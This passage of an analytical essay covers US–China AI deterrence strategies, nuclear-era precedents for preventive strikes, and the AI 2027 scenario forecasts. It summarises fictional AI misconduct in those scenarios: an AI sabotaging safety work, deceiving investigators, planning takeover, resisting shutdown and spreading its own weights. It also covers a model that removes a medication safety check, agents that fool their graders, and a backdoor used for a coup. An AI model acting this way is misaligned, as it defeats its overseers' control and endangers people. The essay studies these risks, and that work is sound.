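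Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals would have far more time to see a chip factory or data centre under construction than to detect a change in how a laboratory uses its models. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. But a limit on chips also holds back harmless and useful AI, so states would then be deterring advanced AI development altogether.

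### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins from the view that superintelligence will come through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields. An AI might master programming years before it can run a biology programme, because experiments and manufacturing take time. No single advance would then give a country complete dominance, and a preventive attack would gain little. The strategy has four elements:

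- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Each would gather as much intelligence as possible on the other's progress, and on accidents and misuse.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far behind.
- Above all, it would make its data centres, power grids and other essential systems hard to disable and quick to recover, and train its population to cope with disruption.

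Mazarr thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, while MAIM depends on each side remaining vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI and does not need to meet the conditions of mutual assured destruction.

AGI Rideout, the strategy Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, has a similar aim. "Rideout" is a term from nuclear strategy for surviving an attack and still being able to respond. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first and however fast. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A country could begin Rideout without anyone else's consent,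 whereas Mazarr's strategy includes promises between rivals.

Spreading an AI programme across several sites can make it much harder to stop. If an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of disabling any one site, and the programme can continue at any of three, the chance of stopping it falls to 34 per cent, provided the attacks succeed or fail independently. Frelinger and Mueller think this makes an attack less tempting, while supporters of MAIM think it protects a bid for dominance just as well as it protects ordinary research. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into American projects and sabotage them without missiles. A country therefore has to choose between protecting its data centres from sabotage and leaving them vulnerable to it, as MAIM requires.

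Some elements of Mazarr's strategy also conflict with each other. He recommends hiding parts of a country's AI infrastructure, but if China did the same, the United States would find it harder to gather the intelligence the strategy requires.

His proposal is most vulnerable to a sudden jump in AI capability. He acknowledges that "a single, profound threshold" could change everything, and that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He found little sign that either government expected such a threshold, since Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest over how widely countries use AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes a gradual path less certain, although faster research at one company is far from military dominance. Resilience would be useful whether progress was gradual or sudden, provided a government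 had built it before any jump.

### The case for a verified halt

A third approach is for states to agree to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI, and to check that everyone complies. This would address loss of control as well as war, because researchers would have more time to learn how to make AI safe. Clark writes that if governments built the necessary tools, they could quickly slow computing worldwide when a dangerous capability appeared, restrict the production of advanced chips, or decide not to build machines smarter than humans. He stresses that society cannot make that choice today.

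Inspectors would concentrate on chips and data centres because these are easier to find than ideas. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspection of data centres and technology that verifies where chips are. In Gan's model of a pause, inspection becomes less effective because both countries keep adding chips, which lets a secret project catch up faster. Halting chip production as well, as Abecassis suggests, would remove that cause, though a cheating country could still use better algorithms to do more with the chips it had.

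A sceptical paper from the National Institute for Public Policy rejects the comparison with arms control. Inspectors can count missiles and treaties can cap them, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and the paper describes the contest as industries competing for inputs. This is a strong objection to limits on what models can do, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which are among those inputs and which inspectors can count.

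An agreement also needs a way to deal with cheating. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and they see MAIM as a path to such a halt. States might therefore still use sabotage to enforce an agreement, but they would have agreed in advance on what counted as a breach, which would reduce the risk of attacking a harmless project.

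Whether to prefer a slowdown backed by threats depends partly on values. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war over sabotage, a peaceful joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of making superintelligence safe from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose also that someone values a future shared with China at 70 per cent of an American-led one, and a nuclear war or an unsafe superintelligence at zero. A peaceful slowdown has an expected value of 0.56 and the race 0.5, so making threats is better only if the chance that they lead to nuclear war is below about 11 per cent. Someone who valued both futures equally would accept a chance of up to 37 per cent. Delaney supports research on verification whichever outcome people prefer, since it would make an agreement possible if governments later wanted one.

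### What the weaker side would have to accept

MAIM gives the most power to the weaker side, which can threaten a project it could not match. But the weaker side must be able to reach the leader's systems and must give up its own bid for dominance. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia has little chance of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that if American security improved so much that Russia could neither steal nor disrupt models, Russia might prefer outright preventive war.

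Under Mazarr's proposal, the weaker side would renounce attacks while still behind and would have to trust the leader to keep its promises after becoming stronger. The difficulty of trusting such promises is the commitment problem that can lead to preventive war. Mazarr answers that a country that keeps up its own investment and protects its essential systems will have less to fear if the leader breaks its promises.

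Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, and it does not depend on Chinese cooperation. A country that was behind in AI could protect itself in much the same way. Work at RAND suggests that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead in the longer competition if they have even modest advantages in resilience. This gives the weaker side a reason to stay calm, unless the winner of the sprint gains the power to end the competition.

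A verified halt would require the weaker side to open its data centres to inspectors and stop trying to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney say that such restraint would lock in the current balance of power. The National Institute for Public Policy paper predicts instead that China would speed up while everyone else slowed down. The first prediction assumes that both sides comply and the second that China cheats, so the disagreement is largely about verification. If both complied, China would stay roughly seven months behind, but if the race continued and research sped up, a seven-month lag could amount to a much wider gap in capability.

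## What states did when a rival's technology leapt ahead

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack or outrun a rival close to building superintelligence. Governments faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons, which writers on AI use most often as a comparison. Archives now show what many leaders believed at the time, how accurate their beliefs were and what they did.

### The race against Germany

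The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and refugee physicists thought their former colleagues in Germany were capable of making a weapon. But German officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and they kept the program small. Their scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

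The Allies could not tell that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and they lost lives and aircraft attacking the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for German reactor research. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* how a British commando raid failed in 1942. Bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany.

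Late that year, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. The government had already spent most of the project's two billion dollars, it was still fighting Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later said his staff never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

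### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic programme before it became a threat. He also thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

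Espionage was one reason the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than the Americans expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The American lead lasted about four years, so without spies it might have lasted five or six. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium.

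Public calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test, even though such a war had become more dangerous. In August 1950, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. *Article Review 91* (Volpe, 2018) discusses a study by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark, who counts a leader as having considered force only if he asked officials to examine whether an attack was feasible, and who finds that President Truman did not ask.

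In the theory of preventive war, a state that is about to lose a large advantage has a strong reason to use it. One explanation for American restraint during the atomic monopoly is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. In May 1949, a military review found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not by themselves force a surrender. The monopoly also did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. American officials expected the monopoly to last years longer, so they never had a known deadline for using it.

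### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 a few years later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap".

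The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. Satellite photographs helped American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers by September 1961, and the true number was probably lower still. President Eisenhower had doubted the supposed missile gap, partly because of secret spy flights over Soviet territory, but he could not explain his doubts without revealing the flights. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, but the United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

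In October 1961, the Pentagon publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength. The next year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to offset his weakness in long-range ones. The disclosure ended the American fear of falling behind, but it also left the Soviet Union looking for a quick way to make up for its weakness. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers this period the closest parallel to the present AI race and argues for reaching détente without first having a Cuban missile crisis.

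### China's bomb

By the early 1960s, American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. Kennedy had long feared the spread of nuclear weapons and doubted that anyone could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending paramilitary teams to attack them, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to sound out Khrushchev about the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had joint military action in mind.

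A State Department study of October 1963 gave a much calmer assessment. It concluded that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's forecast that future problems would be "much like those we face now", mainly border wars and support for revolutionaries. The study recommended no change in American policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it well. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested a bomb on 16 October.

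Whitlark attributes the difference between the two presidents to their beliefs before taking office, since Johnson had more faith in deterrence. Volpe suggests that Johnson, who inherited the options Kennedy had ordered, may instead have concluded that it was too late to stop China. After the test, a committee Johnson appointed again included force among its options. Under either explanation, the intelligence about China did not by itself determine the presidents' decisions.

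American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on suspected plutonium reactors could have missed the source of the bomb's fuel.

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered an attack of its own. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then but could deliver very few weapons. Its leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their nuclear forces on alert in October. They also agreed to border talks, and the Soviet Union did not attack. It is still unclear whether the Soviet threat was a bluff.

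### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Israel did attack when it faced a similar prospect. In June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Fuhrmann notes that Iraq was not on the verge of building a weapon.

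Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But research published by Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the raid set off a "far more focused and determined" Iraqi effort to get the bomb. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to succeeding. American bombing in that war missed several sites because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

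In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged that an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied. Iran had spread its nuclear programme over many sites and might have hidden others. It had also never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, whereas Israel had bombed Iraq and Syria only after fighting several wars against them.

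Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The two countries had already exchanged missile and air strikes twice in 2024, so the lack of direct conflict no longer held Israel back. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb, but American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building one. Iran did have enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if it enriched the material further. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites. A BBC report from that week, cited in Castelli's *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint*, described an American intelligence assessment that the programme had survived.

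Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists and immediately claimed responsibility. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech find that such killings may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and could make a country want the bomb more. *Military Solutions to Nuclear Problems*, from the Indian think tank CAPSS, quotes Castelli's warning that tacitly accepting such strikes weakens the international inspection system.

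### How often states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In a survey that extends past 2000, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks, most of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007, or about one every 35 years.

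Serious consideration was more common. Fuhrmann describes seven cases in which one country considered striking another's programme and held back:

- Egypt against Israel in 1967.
- The Soviet Union against South Africa in the 1970s.
- India against Pakistan in the 1980s, when Indira Gandhi approved a raid and called it off at the last minute.
- Pakistan against India in 1984.
- South Korea against North Korea in 1991.
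- The United States against China in the early 1960s.
- The United States against North Korea in 1994.

About two in nine of these deliberations ended in an attack, counting the two peacetime strikes. The true share is probably lower, because some deliberations are still secret. Many leaders never deliberate. Whitlark lists five American presidents who faced a clear nuclear threat and did not consider force.

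Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when the two countries have fought before, when the target is highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests diverge. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same figure for past conflict. Their rerun checked Fuhrmann and Kreps's calculations but not their choice of cases.

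The study also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states, but it counted states that only considered an attack along with those that carried one out. A president who considered a strike and then rejected it for fear of war would therefore count as undeterred. Fuhrmann himself says that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

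### How well the comparison fits AI

The base rate describes attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, so it probably overstates the chance of open attack between the United States and China. Fuhrmann's survey contains no case of one nuclear power bombing another's nuclear programme. The closest precedent is 1969, when the Soviet Union had an overwhelming advantage over China but did not attack. China could do far more damage in return today than it could then. The history is a weaker guide to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, which a government might hope to carry out without starting a war.

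The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identify also fit China better than the United States as a target. The two countries fought in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is highly autocratic. On this evidence, an American attack on a Chinese project would be somewhat more likely than the reverse, though many writers on AI worry about a Chinese attack on an American one.

A leading AI developer does not depend on a single site, so it resembles Iran's nuclear program in 2025 more than Iraq's in 1981. A limited strike gains the attacker little time if it mainly persuades the target to try harder and hide its work, as it did in Iraq.

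Espionage is also more valuable when AI models can be copied. The Soviet Union still needed years of industrial work to use Fuchs's information, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product. A government would therefore be too optimistic if it expected its AI lead to last as long as the four-year American nuclear lead of the 1940s.

The missile gap ended when satellites could count launchers, but photographs cannot show what an AI model can do. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. The Osirak case suggests that this may have limited effect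 between enemies. International inspectors had access to the Iraqi reactor, but Israel bombed it anyway because it did not trust Iraq's intentions.

Private ownership probably makes a race harder to stop. The American government controlled the Manhattan Project and could have closed it when the German threat disappeared. AI companies have customers and investors to satisfy and compete with one another, so they would still have reasons to hurry even if evidence showed that China had fallen behind. Sarah Kreps adds that companies could set off a crisis that no government intended. Ferguson hopes that détente between the United States and China would also ease competition among American companies, but nuclear history provides no test of this because governments ran the bomb programmes themselves.

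Past rivals also gained less from their weapons than others had feared. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that states with nuclear weapons were no better at forcing concessions than states without them. This finding is a reason to doubt that coming second in AI would be fatal. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might do things a bomb cannot, such as disabling an opponent's defences without killing anyone.

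Leaders overestimated Germany's bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, and underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. They usually had years to find out more or change their minds. Almost four years passed between Sputnik and the intelligence estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap, and the Kennedy and Johnson administrations debated China's nuclear programme for nearly as long. If an AI system's capability jumped within months, a government could make the same mistakes and have to act before it discovered them.

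## Written scenarios of a race to superintelligence

No historical case shows a capability jump that took only months, so some forecasters have described how one might unfold in scenario forecasts, which are dated stories where each event has to follow from earlier ones. A payoff table can show that two countries have reason to race, but a scenario writer also has to decide who learns of a breakthrough, how soon the rival finds out and what each side does next. The best-known scenario forecast is AI 2027.

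### How five writers built AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, then discarded the first complete draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing an ending in which AI destroys humanity, they wrote a more hopeful one that branches off at a late turning point.

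The story rests on weaker evidence as it goes on. For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development, they had to rely much more on judgement. During that year, the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The writers thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take from about ten weeks to five years. Governments would behave very differently at those two speeds, but the story follows only one speed in between.

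In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He and his colleagues acknowledge that many of its other predictions were wrong.

### From automated research to a vote

The leading company in AI 2027 is a fictional American laboratory called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It wants to stay ahead of both China and its American rivals, so it concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster with help from its model Agent-1. This also makes OpenBrain a more attractive target for theft, because a Chinese laboratory that stole Agent-1's weights would gain nearly the same speed-up. OpenBrain has only the security of an ordinary fast-growing technology company.

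In mid-2026, China's leader decides that his country can no longer risk falling behind. He makes Chinese AI companies share their research and begins to merge the best teams around one company, DeepCent, at a huge new data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Some officials propose blockading or invading Taiwan. Chinese spies think they can steal a full set of model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

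Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research, arrives in January 2027. The safety team finds that if it escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other computers and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use. The only people who know what it can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies who have worked inside the company for years. China therefore learns what the secrecy was mainly meant to hide from it, while the American public and America's allies do not.

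In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, and officials are most interested in its ability to hack. The president decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents from copying the model's weights in under two hours. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because DeepCent has already cut its main site off from outside networks. The United States and China both move military forces around Taiwan.

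The theft draws the government further into OpenBrain and makes the company more secretive. Military and intelligence officers join its security team. By May, anyone working on its models needs a security clearance, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses people sympathetic to AI safety for fear they might become whistleblowers. It had promised to show new models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment, so it does not show the institute the models it keeps internal.

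By August, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster. The White House plans for the possible loss of its lead. One option is to seize the data centres of other American companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The White House also asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. China has stronger reasons than the United States to want an arms control treaty, but its approaches fail because American officials would rather widen their lead. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips.

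In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its researchers soon suspect that the model is misaligned, pursuing goals they did not intend. When they add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. The evidence isn't proof, but the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to the weaker Agent-3. However, DeepCent is only two months behind.

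A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

By this point, each of the three pressures has strengthened the others. OpenBrain's race with its rivals produced a model worth stealing. The theft helped DeepCent stay close and gave the government a reason for more secrecy, which removed some of the people most likely to object. Because OpenBrain's lead is small, it could lose that lead by being cautious, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

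### Two votes and two endings

The endings diverge when two of the committee's ten members change sides.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| American lead | Grows to three months by November | Disappears by December, then returns through greater compute |
| Talks with China in late 2027 | The president rejects a Chinese offer of major concessions | The talks produce nothing |
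| End of the arms race | A treaty in 2029, which two misaligned AIs design for their own benefit | A treaty in 2028, which an AI loyal to its American overseers negotiates with a misaligned Chinese one |
| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People survive, a small American committee controls the strongest AI, and China's government falls |

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty because he fears that America could overthrow his government and that AI could escape control. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" By 2028, each country's AI is persuading its generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the generals are giving the AI more and more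 control over their own weapons.

The slowdown is brief. The committee cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, and investigators find enough lies in the copies' separate accounts to justify shutting Agent-4 down. Its replacement makes research only 20 times faster, down from 70, but people can follow its reasoning. OpenBrain loses its lead, and the president gives it most of the compute of five American competitors. It now has five times as much compute as DeepCent, so China again expects to fall far behind and considers war. The president nevertheless adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose", betting that China will not fight or that the two countries could make a deal before a war turned nuclear.

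Neither ending contains a great-power war, although in both China is in much the same position as the declining state in the bargaining theory of war. Each time, a treaty prevents the war by having the two countries replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that enforces the terms. Such a system could solve the commitment problem, because a country could not easily break its promise after growing stronger. But designing it takes superintelligent AI, so China has to wait through the months when it has most reason to attack, and the plot gives little explanation of why it waits. The treaty saves people if at least one of the AIs that negotiate it is loyal to them and dooms them if none is, so the outcome depends on the vote about Agent-4.

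Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend neither ending, though they think the vote to slow down is the better choice. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that the hopeful ending is flawed because Agent-4 submits to being shut down, when it would probably find some way to resist.

### What changes with several laboratories

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of AI 2027 and changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back.

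Close competition drives the companies to release powerful models early, because they need the revenue to pay for more compute. A hospital network uses a model sold by NeuroMorph to update its medication software. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. Public anger leads Congress to require laboratories to hand over their best models for government testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, compared with OpenBrain's 3 per cent in AI 2027. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government is better prepared, and the president orders a shutdown even though experts are unsure and China may pull ahead.

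By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal it and formed an alliance with DeepCent's AI. It later spreads its weights across the internet and offers to help dozens of governments protect themselves against American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. The United States offers other countries a share of its compute if they allow inspections. In December 2027, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

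The crisis ends in a treaty. The chips needed to enforce it will take almost a year to make, so the signatories have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute for the first few months. The three leading AIs have also secretly agreed to divide up the rest of the universe, with a quarter going to the one loyal to America. Kokotajlo finds this sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs.

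The scenario suggests that competition within one country could reduce secrecy, because products on the market show the public what AI can do, though it also adds to the pressure to hurry. It is weak evidence that more competition makes the world safer overall, because the writer also assumed that AI was somewhat easier to align and that the American government was more competent, and either assumption could account for the better outcome. He gave little weight to the extra pressure because OpenBrain already spent so little on safety in the original scenario.

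### Three outcomes if nobody cooperates

A different approach is to ask which endings are possible at all. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour and Miotti (2025) assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI. They also assume that AI takes over the main bottlenecks in AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead could only grow. From these premises they derive three outcomes:

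- One superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage and dominates the world.
- A country that is losing attacks the leader's programme, which leads to a war between major powers.
- People lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of power.

War is likely if the losing country can tell in time that it is losing the race, either because AI progress is easy to predict or because it can observe the leading country's programme. A leading country that hid its progress well enough might therefore avoid an attack, although Sarah Kreps expects secrecy to make war more likely.

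The claim that a lead can only grow is doubtful. In AI 2027, DeepCent closes much of its gap by stealing a model, and a follower can also copy published ideas. The first outcome may also be less stable than it looks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the government that built it. An engineer could prepare one by hiding a backdoor in the system.

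Amadori and colleagues pay more attention than most writers to middle powers, countries too weak to compete in the race or to stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by refusing to supply chips and chipmaking equipment, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. Such a threat would be hard to believe, because nobody could say which advance would trigger it and the country making it would have no smaller step to take first.

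That leaves what Amadori and colleagues call the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If the chance of winning were 50 per cent and each later condition were 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones had held, the wager would succeed about one time in four. A later paper from the same project, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that middle powers instead make a binding agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers.

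America's allies have even less influence in AI 2027, where they receive limited access to older models and learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper. They have far more influence in the scenario with several laboratories, because Agent-4 needs governments to host it and the United States must compete with it for their loyalty.

### If progress stalls

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that range from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios are meant to help governments test whether a policy would still make sense in very different futures. CFG asked outside experts for comments and talked informally with the AI 2027 team, so the two projects are not fully independent.

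In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI models in 2026 are smarter but still make basic reasoning errors. Useful training data runs short, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, and Europe builds on freely available models. By 2027, progress is mainly in smaller, cheaper systems that run on local machines and suit particular languages and communities. The scenario can end well, with widespread access and greater resilience, or badly, in what CFG calls "Decentralised Mayhem".

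The Plateau's dates have already proved wrong, since American investment and AI capability both kept growing fast in 2026. Progress could still stall later, which would remove much of the reason for a hurried attack. Amadori and colleagues warn that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate wealth and power as jobs disappear, and flood democracies with personalized propaganda. They do not try to forecast this case in detail because it would depend on many factors rather than one.

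### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Enough time has passed to check the early predictions in AI 2027. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on Alexander's blog, credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge, but METR's measurements show rapid gains on software tasks. The scenario was also nearly right about the gap between Chinese and American models.

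The American government intervened sooner than in the story. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary from the same blog, Washington takes notice in early 2027, possibly after seeing what AI could do in cyberwarfare, and brings the laboratories into a relationship like that of defence contractors. According to SDA Bocconi's *AI geopolitics*, the government actually blocked Fable 5, the "twin" of Anthropic's Mythos, in June 2026. If hacking was the main worry, the scenario was right about the cause. But the government in the scenario left the models with the company and tightened security around them instead of blocking a product.

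Two other political assumptions look wrong so far. By the start of 2026, several American companies were close to the lead, and no single laboratory dominated as OpenBrain does in the story. China also had not visibly merged its AI companies, and the assumed merger affects much of the later plot. DeepCent keeps up because it has almost all of China's compute, and American sabotage fails because DeepCent has moved much of that compute to a hardened site. If several Chinese companies shared the chips, a stolen model would help each of them less and cyberattacks might do more harm, so the committee might have had longer than two months to investigate Agent-4.

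Iran attacked data centres in March 2026, earlier than in either scenario. In AI 2027, the Pentagon only draws up plans for such attacks, and in the later scenario, drones strike the Emirates in December 2027. Iran's attack took place during a wider conflict with the United States, so it shows that data centres have become targets in war, not that countries will go to war to stop AI progress.

### The trouble with a convincing story

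Adding detail to a scenario makes it more believable but less likely to be true. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, far fewer than AI 2027, and each is 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened. A reader might find every step convincing, but the chance of all eight happening is only 17 per cent.

AI 2027 calls its task impossible and describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. It compares the exercise to the war games in which the American military rehearses a conflict over Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. It also argues that being specific lets others check its predictions later, and it offered prizes for rival scenarios. A notice added later says that the scenario's dates were earlier than its writers' median forecasts.

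Those are good reasons to write scenarios, but they do not show how likely the main conclusion is, which depends on the steps it needs. OpenBrain would face much the same choice about Agent-4 if nobody had leaked the memo. Without the theft, though, it might have had a much longer lead and far less reason to hurry. Amadori and colleagues maintain that fast progress makes the future easier to predict, because access to AI outweighs everything else. The AI Futures Project's stories are evidence against this, since two votes on a committee make the difference between extinction and survival, and a single AI's refusal to shut down leads to yet another outcome.

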